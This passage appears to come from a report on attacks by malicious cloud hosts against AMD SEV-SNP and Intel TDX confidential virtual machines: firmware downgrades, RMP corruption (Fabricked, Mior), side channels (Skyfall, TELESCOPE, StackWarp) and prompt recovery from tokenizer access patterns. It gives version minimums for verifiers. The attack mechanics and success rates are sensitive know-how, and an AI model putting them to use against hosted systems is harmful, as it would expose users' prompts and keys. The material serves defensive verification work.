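In 2021, Buhren, Jacob and colleagues had already proposed deriving keys from the firmware's contents. The boot ROM would use a hash of the boot loader's code instead of its version number. An attacker could still run malicious code, but the resulting seeds would depend on that code and would not match AMD's certificates for genuine firmware.

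The design has considerable practical drawbacks. AMD can currently release several builds under one security version number that share a key. With keys based on each build's contents, even an update with no security fix would require new certificates. A host could no longer install new firmware and keep signing under the old version while its customers fetched the new certificates. Both groups of researchers acknowledge this loss, and Buhren, Jacob and colleagues say they could not fully judge the design's practicality without knowing AMD's requirements.

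AMD can change the boot ROM or the fuse hardware only in new chips. On existing Milan processors, it can keep fixing firmware and raising version numbers, but anyone with a chip's root seed can compute the key for each new version as soon as AMD defines it. The remaining defense is for verifiers to stop accepting Milan chips.

### What is known about newer processors

MilanLaunchy does not work on AMD's Genoa (Zen 4) and Turin (Zen 5) generations. The signature still covers the encrypted firmware, but the signed header now includes a hash of the decrypted code. After decrypting the firmware, the secure processor checks the result against this hash, so firmware decrypted with the wrong key fails.

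It is less clear whether BadFuse would work on newer chips. Shen and Qin demonstrated the writable fuses only on Milan and limit their conclusion to that generation. Testing a newer chip would require another way to run code on its secure processor.

At least two such ways may have existed. In May, AMD (2026) disclosed CVE-2025-61972, a missing lock bit that could let a host administrator run code on the secure processor. A lock bit is a switch that, once set, should prevent further changes to a hardware setting. The flaw affects the EPYC 9004 and 9005 series and has a severity score of 8.5 out of 10, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-61972* (2026). The fixes are in GenoaPI 1.0.0.H and TurinPI 1.0.0.8.

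The same two packages contain the fixes for the physical attack that AMD disclosed in August 2026, crediting Muyan Shen. AMD released those fixes for its EPYC server processors before Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy or BadFuse.

If a host could downgrade a Genoa or Turin machine to firmware with one of these flaws, an attacker might obtain the seeds for that version. The hash chain should still protect newer versions, as AMD intended on Milan, unless the attacker can also obtain the root seed. That depends on whether AMD protected the newer chips' fuses against writing, which its disclosures about these flaws do not show. Nobody has publicly demonstrated extracting the root seed on either generation, but no public evidence rules it out.

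### A downgrade flaw that an update can fix

With a different downgrade flaw, CVE-2025-52536, the versioned key works as AMD intended. AMD (2026) found the flaw internally and disclosed it in February. The SEV firmware did not properly prevent changes to a lock bit, which could let a privileged attacker downgrade the firmware. According to stack.watch's *AMD SEV Firmware Downgrade via Lock Bit Modification* (2026), software could still program the protected controls after the lock had been set. AMD has published few other details, and the severity score is 6.7 out of 10.

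The mistake was in firmware that AMD can replace. AMD released fixed versions in spring 2025, nine to ten months before the disclosure. The bulletin lists the firmware versions in hexadecimal; the table shows them in the decimal form that Linux displays.

| Generation | First fixed SNP firmware | Security version number | Fix released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | 1.55.31 | 26 | May 2, 2025 |
| Genoa | 1.55.43 | 25 | May 8, 2025 |
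| Turin | 1.55.61 | 2 | April 18, 2025 |

A verifier can require these versions as minimums. The Milan server in Red Hat's bug report would fail this check, because its SNP firmware was at version 24 even after the update. The minimums should be higher still, since the same bulletin lists other flaws whose fixes need version 27 on Milan and Genoa and version 4 on Turin.

An attacker who downgrades a Genoa machine and steals its seed for SNP firmware version 24 cannot sign a report for version 25, so a verifier that requires version 25 will reject the forgery. On Milan, an attacker who has extracted the root seed can sign a report for version 26 or any later version, so the same requirement does not stop them, though the verifier can still use it to reject reports from honest operators who have not installed the update.

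## Patched flaws that return with old firmware (EntrySign, Fabricked and Mior)

EntrySign, Fabricked and Mior are flaws that each let a malicious host get past SEV-SNP. AMD has issued or scheduled updates for all three, but a host that can reinstall an older BIOS package can bring the flaws back. AMD relies on version numbers to contain them. If the processor's root seed is still secret, a host running old firmware can sign reports only under the old version number. An update therefore protects a remote customer only if the customer's verifier rejects reports from older versions. This check does not stop an attacker who has extracted a Milan chip's root seed.

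### EntrySign and false microcode

Every AMD processor has some microcode built into read-only memory (ROM) and accepts updates to it. The updates are lost when the machine restarts, so it has to load them again each time. The processor is supposed to accept only updates signed by AMD, but researchers at Google found that its signature check was faulty. AMD describes the flaw, CVE-2024-56161, as improper signature verification in the ROM's microcode loader and gives it a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. Someone with administrator rights on the host could load their own microcode, which would control how the cores carry out a confidential virtual machine's instructions.

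AMD cannot rewrite the ROM in chips it has sold, so it released new microcode that helps block malicious updates once loaded. This is enough for an operator protecting their own server, but a remote customer also needs evidence that the host loaded the fix. The microcode version in an attestation report is weak evidence by itself, because an attacker who forges microcode may also be able to choose its version number. According to AMD's bulletin, AMD-SB-3019, some platforms also need new SNP firmware before they can attest to the fix. That firmware runs on the secure processor, separately from the main cores, and AMD raised its security version number. Naples and Rome, which do not support SEV-SNP, needed only the microcode.

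AMD lists the required SNP firmware versions as TCB[SNP] 0x18 (24 in decimal) for Milan and 0x17 (23) for Genoa. Each microcode value below is the last byte of AMD's full patch level, also in decimal.

| Processor | SNP firmware | SNP security version | Microcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | 1.55.29 | 24 | 219 |
| Milan-X | 1.55.29 | 24 | 68 |
| Genoa | 1.55.40 | 23 | 84 |
| Genoa-X | 1.55.40 | 23 | 79 |
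| Bergamo and Siena | 1.55.40 | 23 | 25 |

A verifier needs separate microcode minimums for Milan and Milan-X, even though both belong to the EPYC 7003 generation. A shared minimum of 219 would reject patched Milan-X machines, and a shared minimum of 68 would accept unpatched Milan machines. To choose the right minimum, the verifier has to check the processor's stepping as well as its family and model, because AMD's identification codes for Milan and Milan-X differ only in the last digit, which is the stepping.

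The verifier has to check both the SNP firmware and the microcode, because a machine such as the Milan server in Red Hat's bug report could meet the minimum SNP firmware version without having the microcode fix. AMD tells operators to update the BIOS and restart before relying on attestation, but does not explain what the new SNP firmware checks.

Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers, wrote on a public security mailing list that customers could confirm the fix through the SNP value in their reports. Bachmeyer (2025) replied in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, asking how a virtual machine could trust that check if the attacker controlled the microcode beneath it. A virtual machine cannot trust its own check of the report, because the false microcode would run the check. A verifier on another machine does not have this problem. The secure processor is a separate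 Arm core that signs with a key tied to its firmware version, so false microcode on the main cores does not give old SNP firmware the key for version 24.

AMD's bulletin also describes limits on hot-loading, in which the operating system loads new microcode without a restart. Hot-loading no longer works after some of the listed updates. To hot-load microcode newer than the bulletin's versions, Milan servers need at least the MilanPI 1.0.0.F firmware package, and Genoa servers need at least GenoaPI 1.0.0.E. Trying to do so on an older BIOS causes a processor fault. An operator who delays the BIOS update for EntrySign may therefore be unable to install later microcode fixes through the operating system.

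### How the Reverse Map Table starts up

Fabricked and Mior both attack the RMP, AMD's table of page ownership, while the machine is setting it up. The RMP sits in ordinary memory, where the hypervisor could overwrite it. To prevent this, some of the table's entries block the main cores from writing to the memory that holds the table, but this protection doesn't exist until those entries have been written.

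AMD gives this job to the secure processor. The hypervisor sets aside memory for the table and asks the secure processor to initialize it.

In *RMPocalypse*, Schlüter and Shinde (2025) showed that this handover was unsafe because the main cores could still interfere while the secure processor was filling in the table. A single write was enough to break SEV-SNP on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, the designs behind Milan, Genoa and Turin. SecurityWeek lists the flaw as CVE-2025-0033, a race condition with a severity score of 6.0. AMD released fixes in October 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). These addressed writes by the main cores during initialization, whereas Fabricked prevents the secure processor's own writes from reaching the table.

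### Fabricked: writes that never reach memory

AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips and connects them with an internal network called Infinity Fabric. The network sends each request either to memory or to a device, such as a network card. The secure processor appears to set the memory routes before the main cores start, and software on those cores cannot change them. The BIOS sets the device routes, because the motherboard's maker knows which devices are attached. The BIOS should then signal the secure processor to lock the settings.

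In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found that the secure processor never checked whether the device routes had been locked. A malicious BIOS could skip the request to lock them and leave them open to change. They also found that Infinity Fabric wrongly applies the device routes first when the secure processor requests memory, although it ignores them for requests from a main core.

The hypervisor could therefore assign the RMP's addresses to a device that did not exist. The secure processor wrote the table's initial entries, the network discarded them, and SEV-SNP still reported a successful start, as Tom's Hardware explains. The secure processor's firmware checked that the RMP was in real memory and did not overlap with a device, but these checks were ineffective because the attacker changed the routing directly, which left the firmware's map of memory out of date.

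The RMP then contained whatever the hypervisor had put there. The hypervisor could keep changing page permissions after start-up by making the table's memory writable.

### Reading memory and forging reports

The secure processor keeps an encrypted record for each confidential virtual machine, containing a measurement of the machine's initial software along with settings such as whether debugging is on. In debug mode, the hypervisor can use the secure processor to decrypt or change the virtual machine's memory. Customers can see this setting in the attestation report and refuse a machine with debugging on.

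Schlüter and colleagues turned debugging on after attestation, when the customer had already accepted the machine. The record that holds the debug bit has no integrity check of its own, so only the RMP stops the hypervisor from overwriting it. They could not choose what the encrypted data would decrypt to, but each change had an even chance of setting the debug bit, so the attack should take two attempts on average. Across 1,006 experiments, it took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds, with a maximum of 21 attempts. The virtual machine could not detect the failed attempts or the successful one.

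The same access let them forge a report. They started a harmless virtual machine and copied its measurement, then started an altered one and replaced its measurement with the copy. Every time the altered machine requested a report, the secure processor signed one that described the harmless software. An AI provider could use this method to run a model server that records prompts while its reports describe the version auditors approved.

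Unlike forging reports with Milan's root seed, this attack does not give the attacker the signing key. The secure processor still runs AMD's firmware and signs with the key for that firmware's version, so a verifier can use the version number to reject the report even though the measurement is false.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), also known as AMD-SB-3034, gives these minimums for the flaw, CVE-2025-54510:

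| Processors | Fixed firmware package | Minimum SNP security version |
|---|---|---|
| Milan | MilanPI 1.0.0.J | 29 (0x1D), with "mitigation bit = 4" |
| Genoa and EPYC 8004 | GenoaPI 1.0.0.H | 28 (0x1C) |
| Turin | TurinPI 1.0.0.8 | 5 (0x5) |

The mitigation bit for Milan is probably one of the fix-specific bits that AMD has begun to add. The SNP minimums are higher than those for EntrySign, so a verifier that enforces the higher values no longer needs the older ones, but it still needs to enforce the separate microcode minimums.

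AMD's description mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", but the bulletin also includes updates for Milan (Zen 3) and Genoa (Zen 4). Schlüter and colleagues tested one Zen 5 processor, an EPYC 9135, and had no compatible motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4. Verifiers should apply the minimums to all three generations. They should also give little weight to AMD's severity score of 5.9, which includes no loss of confidentiality even though the researchers used the flaw to read a virtual machine's memory.

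The researchers proposed that the secure processor check the lock, or set it itself, and then rebuild its map of memory. AMD's description of the flaw as a "missing lock verification" fits this proposal. The researchers also proposed that the network send the secure processor's memory requests by the memory routes, as it does for the main cores. They could not tell whether this second change would require new firmware or a new generation of processors, and AMD's bulletin does not mention it.

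### Mior: writes that go to a graphics card

In November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published Mior, another attack on the same stage of start-up. It sends the secure processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls (XCA, *Mior* project page, 2026).

The team used a graphics card. They believe the secure processor reads back the values it has written to the RMP, which a card with its own memory can return but a nonexistent device cannot. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), start-up finished without errors but left part of the real table uninitialized, including the entry that protects the table itself. The hypervisor could then rewrite the RMP's protections.

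From there the attack resembled Fabricked. The team turned on debugging in a confidential virtual machine that had it disabled, then used the secure processor's debug commands to read and change the virtual machine's memory. This succeeded in all 1,000 attempts across two test runs. In a separate test, they copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious virtual machine, whose reports then described the harmless software.

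Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding enabled. In debug mode the secure processor decrypts the memory for the hypervisor, so the hypervisor does not need to read the ciphertext. Requiring ciphertext hiding during verification therefore does not protect against Mior.

The team ran Mior on one EPYC 9135, the same model used in the Fabricked tests. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no setup that let them change the BIOS on those generations. The attack needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card. Servers that run language models usually have several graphics cards, so the device requirement adds little difficulty there.

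According to the team, Mior is a separate flaw from Fabricked and unrelated to its fix. It also worked on firmware that predates the fix. A verifier needs the values that AMD publishes for Mior and should not rely on the Fabricked minimums to protect against it.

Two other attacks interfere with how the secure processor accesses memory. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) changed the addresses of internal devices so that the secure processor wrote values chosen by the attacker. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the data that the secure processor read from memory differ from the data in the main cores' caches, which allowed reads and writes inside a fully attested virtual machine.

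### Whether the host can control the BIOS

Fabricked and Mior both require a modified BIOS, which is hard to install on some servers. Motherboard makers can add a separate chip that allows only a BIOS they have signed, following guidance from the US standards agency NIST. Schlüter and colleagues used an ASRock motherboard that accepts custom firmware. They did not test rented cloud servers, because providers restrict BIOS changes and a mistake could have left a machine unable to start.

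The researchers reply that SEV-SNP should withstand a hostile BIOS anyway. "AMD explicitly distrusts the UEFI," the Mior team says, referring to the modern form of BIOS. The protection that motherboard makers add is not part of SEV-SNP, and the secure processor does not interact with it. Some large cloud companies also use their own custom motherboards, so the company that decides which BIOS a machine will accept may be the one the customer wants to keep out.

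An intruder who has broken into the hypervisor, or a single dishonest employee, may be unable to replace the BIOS, but a company that owns its servers and chooses its motherboards realistically can. EntrySign requires less access, since AMD lists only local administrator rights. BREAKFAST and STALEUS both describe a malicious hypervisor as the attacker, so protecting the BIOS may not be enough to stop attacks on the secure processor's view of memory.

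Intel uses signed code on the main cores to check how the BIOS has configured the machine. Schlüter and colleagues could not test a similar attack on TDX because Intel does not document its memory routing. They cite a review in which Google examined the threat of a malicious BIOS and found no weakness, though Google noted that the lack of specifications and source code made the evaluation harder.

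### How long customers were exposed

AMD gives fixes to server makers before it announces a flaw, and the makers then prepare a BIOS update for each product. Before the announcement, an operator may be able to install the fix, but customers have no bulletin listing the version to require.

| Flaw and processors | Fix released | Public disclosure | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntrySign, Milan | December 13, 2024 | February 3, 2025 | 52 days |
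| EntrySign, Genoa | December 16, 2024 | February 3, 2025 | 49 days |
| Fabricked, Turin | November 26, 2025 | April 14, 2026 | 139 days |
| Fabricked, Milan | December 2, 2025 | April 14, 2026 | 133 days |
| Fabricked, Genoa | December 15, 2025 | April 14, 2026 | 120 days |
| Mior | August 12, 2026 (SEV firmware) | November 2026 | About three months |

The EntrySign dates in the last two columns refer to AMD's bulletin. Ormandy had mentioned the flaw in his message on January 22, twelve days before the bulletin.

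Customers were exposed to Fabricked for longer than the table shows. Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw on August 3, 2025, and the first fixed package followed 115 days later. AMD published the new minimum 254 days after the report, so even customers who adopted it that day had been exposed throughout that time, and the flaw existed before the report. Customers whose verifiers never adopted the new minimum remain exposed, because they cannot tell whether the host has installed the fix or removed it.

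At least part of the fix came after the announcement for EntrySign on Turin and for Mior on all processors. AMD added Zen 5 to the EntrySign bulletin on April 7, 2025, 63 days after first publishing it, and planned to release the Turin package that month. For Mior, AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware in December 2026, 18 to 48 days after The Hacker News reported the attack on November 13. Server makers then need time to turn that firmware into BIOS updates.

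Keeping a flaw secret until operators have patched it is harder to justify when the operator may be the attacker. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers must hear about such a flaw before their customers do in order to install the fix in time. The researchers told only AMD and left AMD to coordinate with everyone else. A customer can shorten its exposure by requiring each new SNP version once it is widely available, without waiting for AMD to explain what it fixes. But the verifier will then also reject honest operators whose server makers are slow to deliver updates.

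Loading fixed SNP firmware through a live update could raise the version number without repairing an RMP that the host had corrupted during start-up, unless the new firmware checked or rebuilt the table. AMD's fix for Fabricked comes in platform packages that require a restart, but for Mior it lists SEV firmware separately, months ahead of the platform firmware. If the Mior firmware can be loaded live and does not recheck the table, a higher SNP version alone would not show that the machine had started safely.

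## Processor flaws that leak or corrupt protected data

Fabricked and Mior corrupt a table that SEV-SNP depends on. A host can instead exploit the cores that run the virtual machine's instructions. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because a core has to decrypt data before using it.

Customers can use the attestation report to confirm fixes made through new microcode and some settings, but they can confirm a fix to the software inside the virtual machine only if the measurement covers that software.

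### How a discarded calculation leaves a trace

In speculative execution, a processor runs instructions before it knows they are needed. Fetching a value from main memory can take hundreds of processor cycles, so the processor predicts what the program will do next and carries on instead of waiting. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.

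Suppose a program stores a list of ten public numbers. When asked for a position, it checks that the position is between 1 and 10, reads the number there, and uses that number to choose which entry to fetch from a second table. An attacker asks for valid positions many times, so the processor starts to predict that the check will pass. The attacker then asks for position 5,000, which holds a secret byte with the value 83. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the 83 and fetches entry 83 of the second table. The check then fails and the processor discards both results, but entry 83 is now in the cache. If the attacker can also read the second table, they can time a read of each of its 256 entries, and the fastest one reveals the secret.

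Attacks of this kind also threaten ordinary cloud servers. Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* describes VMScape, an attack that stole an encryption key. Linux developers blocked it with a patch that slows the system only slightly. A confidential virtual machine cannot rely on patches to the host's software, because the host may be the attacker.

The host can also time its measurements better than an ordinary attacker, because it controls when the virtual machine runs. A cache measurement is most useful just after the victim has accessed the secret. The host can make a page of memory unavailable, so that the virtual machine stops when it tries to access that page, or interrupt the virtual machine after every instruction, which researchers call single-stepping.

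### Foreshadow and Intel's attestation keys

Foreshadow, disclosed in August 2018, showed that speculative execution could undermine attestation. An Intel processor checks whether a page of memory is available before letting a program use it. When that check failed, affected processors could briefly continue with data from the L1 cache, the one closest to the core, even if the data belonged to an SGX enclave. The researchers extracted the attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave, which let them sign false attestation reports.

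Galowicz, Haas and Prescher of Cyberus Technology studied the same weakness, L1 Terminal Fault, in virtual machines. Their test program, running inside a virtual machine, could reliably read the hypervisor's memory at almost any address, as long as the data was in the L1 cache.

Intel's main remedy for SGX was microcode that clears the L1 cache when the processor leaves an enclave. Intel also raised the security version number, so attestation shows whether a machine has the update. Clearing the cache on exit does not stop an attacker who shares the core through hyper-threading while the enclave is running, so updated machines with hyper-threading on receive the ConfigurationNeeded rating.

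### Transient Scheduler Attacks

AMD disclosed the Transient Scheduler Attacks (TSA) on July 8, 2025. The Hacker News reported that these flaws affect a broad range of AMD processors and leak data through instruction timing. An affected processor can treat a read as finished before detecting that it fetched the wrong data. Later instructions run slightly faster or slower depending on that data, so the attacker measures this timing instead of looking for traces in the cache.

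AMD found the TSA flaws while investigating the research in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether processors keep programs and virtual machines properly isolated. A conference accepted the paper for 2025, but an embargo delayed publication until May 2026. AMD's fixes left gaps, which another team exploited in Skyfall.

### Skyfall: reading what a failed start leaves behind

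A team from ETH Zurich and Google published Skyfall in November 2026, in the same week as Mior. The attack, CVE-2026-40671, uses a shortcut in AMD's L1 data cache.

The cache consists of sets, each with several slots called ways. An address determines which set holds the data, but the data could be in any of that set's ways. To avoid checking them all, the processor predicts the way from a micro-tag, a short hash of the address. Different addresses can have the same micro-tag, so the processor still has to compare the full address afterwards.

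Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses, the actual locations in memory. The micro-tag lets the processor start looking in the cache before the translation finishes. Earlier TSA attacks used micro-tags made from virtual addresses. According to the team's project page, *SKYFALL*, privileged instructions and the processor's internal memory also have micro-tags, made from physical addresses. An attacker can therefore pick a virtual address whose micro-tag matches that of a location they are not allowed to read. The predictor then selects the way that holds the secret, and the attacker can use TSA to infer its value.

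The secret has to be in the cache before the hypervisor can read it. When a virtual machine pauses, the processor saves its registers, the small stores that hold the values a core is working on, and it loads them when the virtual machine resumes. The team found that a hypervisor can deliberately make the resume fail after the processor has cached part of the saved state. The processor then skips its usual cleanup, and the hypervisor can read the data left in the cache.

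The team recovered a virtual machine's saved registers and, in a separate test, a disk-encryption key. Skyfall's ability to read a virtual machine's ordinary memory is much more limited, but the registers are valuable because encryption software has to load a key into them before using it.

For the key test, the team altered the virtual machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, to pause while the key was in registers. A careful customer could detect this, because changing a measured kernel also changes the measurement. The test does not show a complete attack on an unmodified virtual machine. According to The Hacker News, the team says a host could instead use SEV-Step, a single-stepping technique, to pause the machine at the right moment. This looks feasible, because other researchers have already single-stepped SEV-SNP virtual machines precisely enough to alter individual instructions.

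Skyfall also recovered decrypted microcode updates and data from System Management Mode, a highly privileged processor mode reserved for firmware. The decrypted updates could help others look for flaws in AMD's microcode.

AMD fixed the flaw in microcode dated August 12, 2026, and planned to send server makers the platform firmware in November. The microcode version in an attestation report shows whether the fix is installed. Turning off simultaneous multithreading would probably not help, because the hypervisor can wait until the start has failed before reading the data.

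### Leaks that need a setting or a patch inside the virtual machine

PowerHooK recovered bytes of an AES encryption key by measuring power consumption on AMD processors. The processor's power readings are normally too coarse to reveal a key, so the attack uses speculative execution to repeat the same piece of the victim's code and amplify the signal. AMD responded that the attack exploits known weaknesses and depends on access to the processor's power-reading interface. The remedy is therefore to disable those readings, a setting that appears in the attestation report.

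Fixing other leaks requires patching the operating system inside the virtual machine. In November 2026, Google Cloud warned of three side-channel flaws in AMD's Turin processors that could expose one process's data to another in the same virtual machine. According to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026), customers have to patch the operating system and then stop and restart the virtual machine. A verifier then has to replace the old images' measurements in its list of accepted measurements with those of the patched images.

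*SNPeek*, a toolkit for finding leaks in confidential virtual machines, showed that a malicious hypervisor could still observe software through several such leaks. AMD responded that the techniques are known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model. It repeated its advice to write constant-time code, whose behavior does not depend on secrets, and pointed to two features of its Zen 5 processors, ciphertext hiding and virtualized performance counters.

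### TELESCOPE: counting a neighbor's work on Intel TDX

Performance counters record processor events, such as the number of instructions completed, to help programmers find slow code. They can also reveal what a protected program is doing. Researchers had already used them against SEV-SNP to see which way a virtual machine's code branched. Intel's TDX turns the counters off when the processor enters a confidential virtual machine, which seemed to prevent the same attack.

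TELESCOPE, an attack published in June 2026, gets around this when hyper-threading is on. The researchers found that eight counters on Intel's Emerald Rapids processors cover the whole physical core, so the host can run its own code on one of the core's two threads and count events from the confidential virtual machine on the other.

One of these counters records micro-operations, the small steps into which a processor breaks each instruction. In Mbed TLS, a widely used encryption library, the number of steps was enough to recover a 2,048-bit RSA private key. The recovered key differed from the real one by 0.92 bits on average, so an attacker would need to make only small corrections.

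The counter also includes work the processor did speculatively and then discarded. In the earlier example, the program had to use the secret to look something up, which left a trace in the cache. With TELESCOPE, the program only has to speculatively compare the secret with another value and do a different amount of work depending on the result. Code of this kind is common, but attackers previously had little use for it.

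The researchers read a TDX virtual machine's memory at 52.6 bits per second. At that rate, reading a 256-bit encryption key would take about five seconds and a 2,000-character prompt about five minutes, assuming the attacker knew where to look. Reading a gigabyte of model weights would take almost five years, so an attacker who wanted the weights would do better to steal their decryption key and then copy the encrypted file.

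The team also found the kernel's randomized location in memory in under two seconds. In another test, they defeated an OpenSSH feature that sends fake keystrokes to hide a user's typing rhythm. They distinguished real keystrokes from fake ones with an F1 score of 99.6%, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

Turning off hyper-threading removes the core's second thread, which TELESCOPE needs. Constant-time encryption code would protect the RSA key, but not other data that speculative comparisons expose. A verifier cannot tell from the TDX module version or microcode level whether hyper-threading is on, but Intel's certificates for some platforms include a separate flag that it can check.

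### StackWarp: moving a protected program's stack pointer

StackWarp also attacks from the core's other thread, but it changes the virtual machine's behavior instead of reading its data. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues described the flaw in *StackWarp* in January 2026. They found it by systematically changing AMD's internal processor settings from one thread while a confidential virtual machine ran on the other.

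Programs keep temporary values in an area of memory called the stack, along with the address to return to when a function finishes. A register called the stack pointer marks the top of the stack. Because programs add and remove items constantly, AMD's processors have a stack engine that keeps a running total of the changes to the pointer and applies them later.

An undocumented setting turns the stack engine on or off for a whole core, but the core's two threads do not switch at the same time. If the host turns the engine off from one thread while the other is using its stack, the data reaches memory but the stack pointer does not move. Turning the engine back on applies the missing movement all at once. The host can use its own code to build up a movement of a chosen size, then release it as the virtual machine resumes. On an EPYC 9124, a single release moved the pointer by up to 640 bytes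 in either direction.

StackWarp makes a program read the wrong part of its memory. The memory's contents are still correct, so the attack does not need to break SEV-SNP's memory protection. A function may return to the wrong place, or the program may read an old value instead of the result of a password check.

| Goal | Successful attempts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Recover an RSA private key | 49 of 100 | The virtual machine signs the same message twice |
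| Log in through OpenSSH without the password | 7 of 10 | The server accepts password logins |
| Gain administrator rights through `sudo` | 16 of 20 | The attacker can already run programs in the virtual machine |
| Run code in the kernel | 10 of 10 | The attacker can already run programs there and knows the kernel's location |

The RSA attack exploits a common shortcut that computes a signature in two halves. An error in one half lets an attacker calculate the private key from a correct signature and a faulty one. Each attempt took less than a tenth of a second for the RSA attack and up to eight seconds for the login and `sudo` attacks. Failed attempts in these three tests did not crash the virtual machine or the server, so the host could keep trying.

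A host that logged in to an AI service this way could read prompts as they arrived. The attestation report would still describe the approved software, because the measurement covers only what the virtual machine started with.

The results are strongest for AMD's Zen 4 design. The login and `sudo` attacks ran on an EPYC 9124. The kernel test ran on a Ryzen laptop processor that the paper lists as lacking the SEV support needed for a real attack, and the test code only halted the virtual machine's kernel. The paper says StackWarp works on fully patched Zen 5. The only Zen 5 chip it lists is a desktop model without SEV, but AMD confirms that its Zen 5 servers are affected. The same search on an Intel Xeon with TDX produced crashes but no comparable flaw.

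### AMD's rating and fix for StackWarp

AMD's bulletin for CVE-2025-29943 (AMD-SB-3027) gives StackWarp a severity score of 3.2 out of 10 ("Low") under CVSS 3.1 and 4.6 ("Medium") under CVSS 4.0. Both scores are based on no loss of confidentiality and only a small loss of integrity, which is hard to reconcile with StackWarp's use to steal a private key and bypass a password. The scores are also lower because the attacker needs administrator rights on the host. That reduction makes sense for an ordinary server, but SEV-SNP is meant to protect against attackers who have those rights.

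AMD fixed the flaw with microcode, which the operating system can load without a restart. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists these minimum values for the microcode field in an attestation report, converted here to decimal and set beside the minimums for EntrySign:

| Processor | EntrySign | StackWarp |
|---|---|---|
| Milan | 219 | 222 |
| Milan-X | 68 | 71 |
| Genoa | 84 | 86 |
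| Genoa-X | 79 | 81 |
| Bergamo | 25 | 27 |
| Turin | Not in the February 2025 bulletin | 81 |
| Turin Dense | Not in the February 2025 bulletin | 78 |

A machine that meets only the EntrySign minimum is therefore still vulnerable to StackWarp. The bulletin lists fixed microcode for Siena but no attestation value. It lists the older Rome processors as unaffected, although Zhang and colleagues mark one of them, the EPYC 7252, as exploitable. AMD may have done this because the bulletin is about SEV-SNP and Rome supports only earlier forms of SEV.

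AMD released the microcode on July 14, 2025, less than four months after the researchers reported the flaw. It published the bulletin 185 days later, on January 15, 2026, but customers had to wait another 43 days, until February 27, for AMD's official minimum attestation values.

Software inside the virtual machine offers partial protection against StackWarp. AMD's shadow stack keeps a protected copy of each return address and stops the program if the two differ. This would block the kernel attack, but not the `sudo` attack, which changes a value other than a return address. Constant-time code does not help, because StackWarp does not depend on observing secrets. Zhang and colleagues also suggest having the compiler add checks that the stack pointer is within the expected range, but they have not tested this.

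### Refusing a host with multithreading on

TELESCOPE and StackWarp both need the host to run code on the same core as the virtual machine. A server's exposure to StackWarp therefore depends partly on its settings, as an article from the researchers' institute notes (Theobald, *StackWarp*, 2026). Ruiyi Zhang, lead author of the StackWarp paper, advised operators to install the updates and consider temporarily turning off multithreading for virtual machines with especially high integrity requirements, The Hacker News reported.

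On SEV-SNP, a customer who distrusts the operator can use a launch policy that forbids simultaneous multithreading. The secure processor then refuses to start the virtual machine on a server where multithreading is on. The host submits the policy, so it could submit a more permissive one. The attestation report includes the policy that the firmware applied, and the verifier should check it before releasing any keys. The verifier can also check the platform-information bit that shows whether multithreading is on.

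AMD has announced a less drastic option called SMT protection, which keeps a core's other thread idle while a confidential virtual machine is running. Ordinary virtual machines on the same server could still use both threads. The attestation report shows whether the feature is on. Zhang and colleagues expected SMT protection to stop StackWarp but could not test it, because the standard Linux hypervisor did not yet support it.

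Turning multithreading off halves the number of logical processors, so a server with 64 cores would offer 64 instead of 128. This matters to cloud companies that sell capacity by the thread. Computing power usually falls by much less than half, because the two threads were already sharing one core's circuits. For a language model, the loss affects only the CPU's share of the work, such as scheduling requests and encrypting traffic to the GPU. A service whose CPUs are already busy would need more cores to handle the same number of users.

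The customer may also have fewer servers to choose from, since a strict policy rules out every host that keeps multithreading on. On AMD machines with the StackWarp fix, the remaining benefit of turning multithreading off is protection against other leaks between threads, including undiscovered ones. Turning it off does not affect caches that cores share, so a host could still use them to follow a language model's memory accesses.

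## Recovering a user's prompts from memory access patterns

A host that cannot read a confidential virtual machine's memory can still observe which parts of that memory the machine uses. *TDXRay*, which Hornetz and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, uses these access patterns to reconstruct prompts sent to a language model inside Intel TDX. The attack does not decrypt memory or rely on speculative execution.

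### Why splitting text into tokens reveals it

A tokenizer splits a prompt into tokens and looks up each token's number in a table. Llama 3.2's table has 128,256 entries. To avoid searching all of them, the tokenizer in the study applies a hash function to the token's text, which gives the number of a bucket, a short list of entries. It then goes down that list until it finds the matching text.

The vocabulary and the hash function are public, so anyone can work out which entries each bucket contains and in what order. Hornetz and colleagues give an example with two words, where the underscore stands for a space:

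| Text | Bucket | Entries visited, in order | Token number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | 2,813 | PAINT, Hello | 9,259 |
| _World | 3,642 | _Gener, thereum, _World | 4,109 |

If the tokenizer reads the entry for "PAINT", then the one for "Hello", and stops, the host knows that the text was "Hello". Encryption does not prevent this, because the host already knows what is stored at each location and only needs to learn which locations the tokenizer reads.

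To carry out this version of the attack, the host needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights. A company could avoid it by building its own secret vocabulary, but most confidential models are adapted from public ones and usually keep the public vocabulary.

Real traces are messier than the example because the tokenizer in the study tries many fragments before choosing the final tokens, and some of those fragments are not in the vocabulary. A failed search ends at the last entry in the bucket, which the host mistakes for a match. But the tokenizer then looks up the final tokens in order, so the prompt appears as readable passages among the fragments. The researchers used a small language model, GPT-5 nano, to pick out these passages.

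### How the host sees which entries the tokenizer visits

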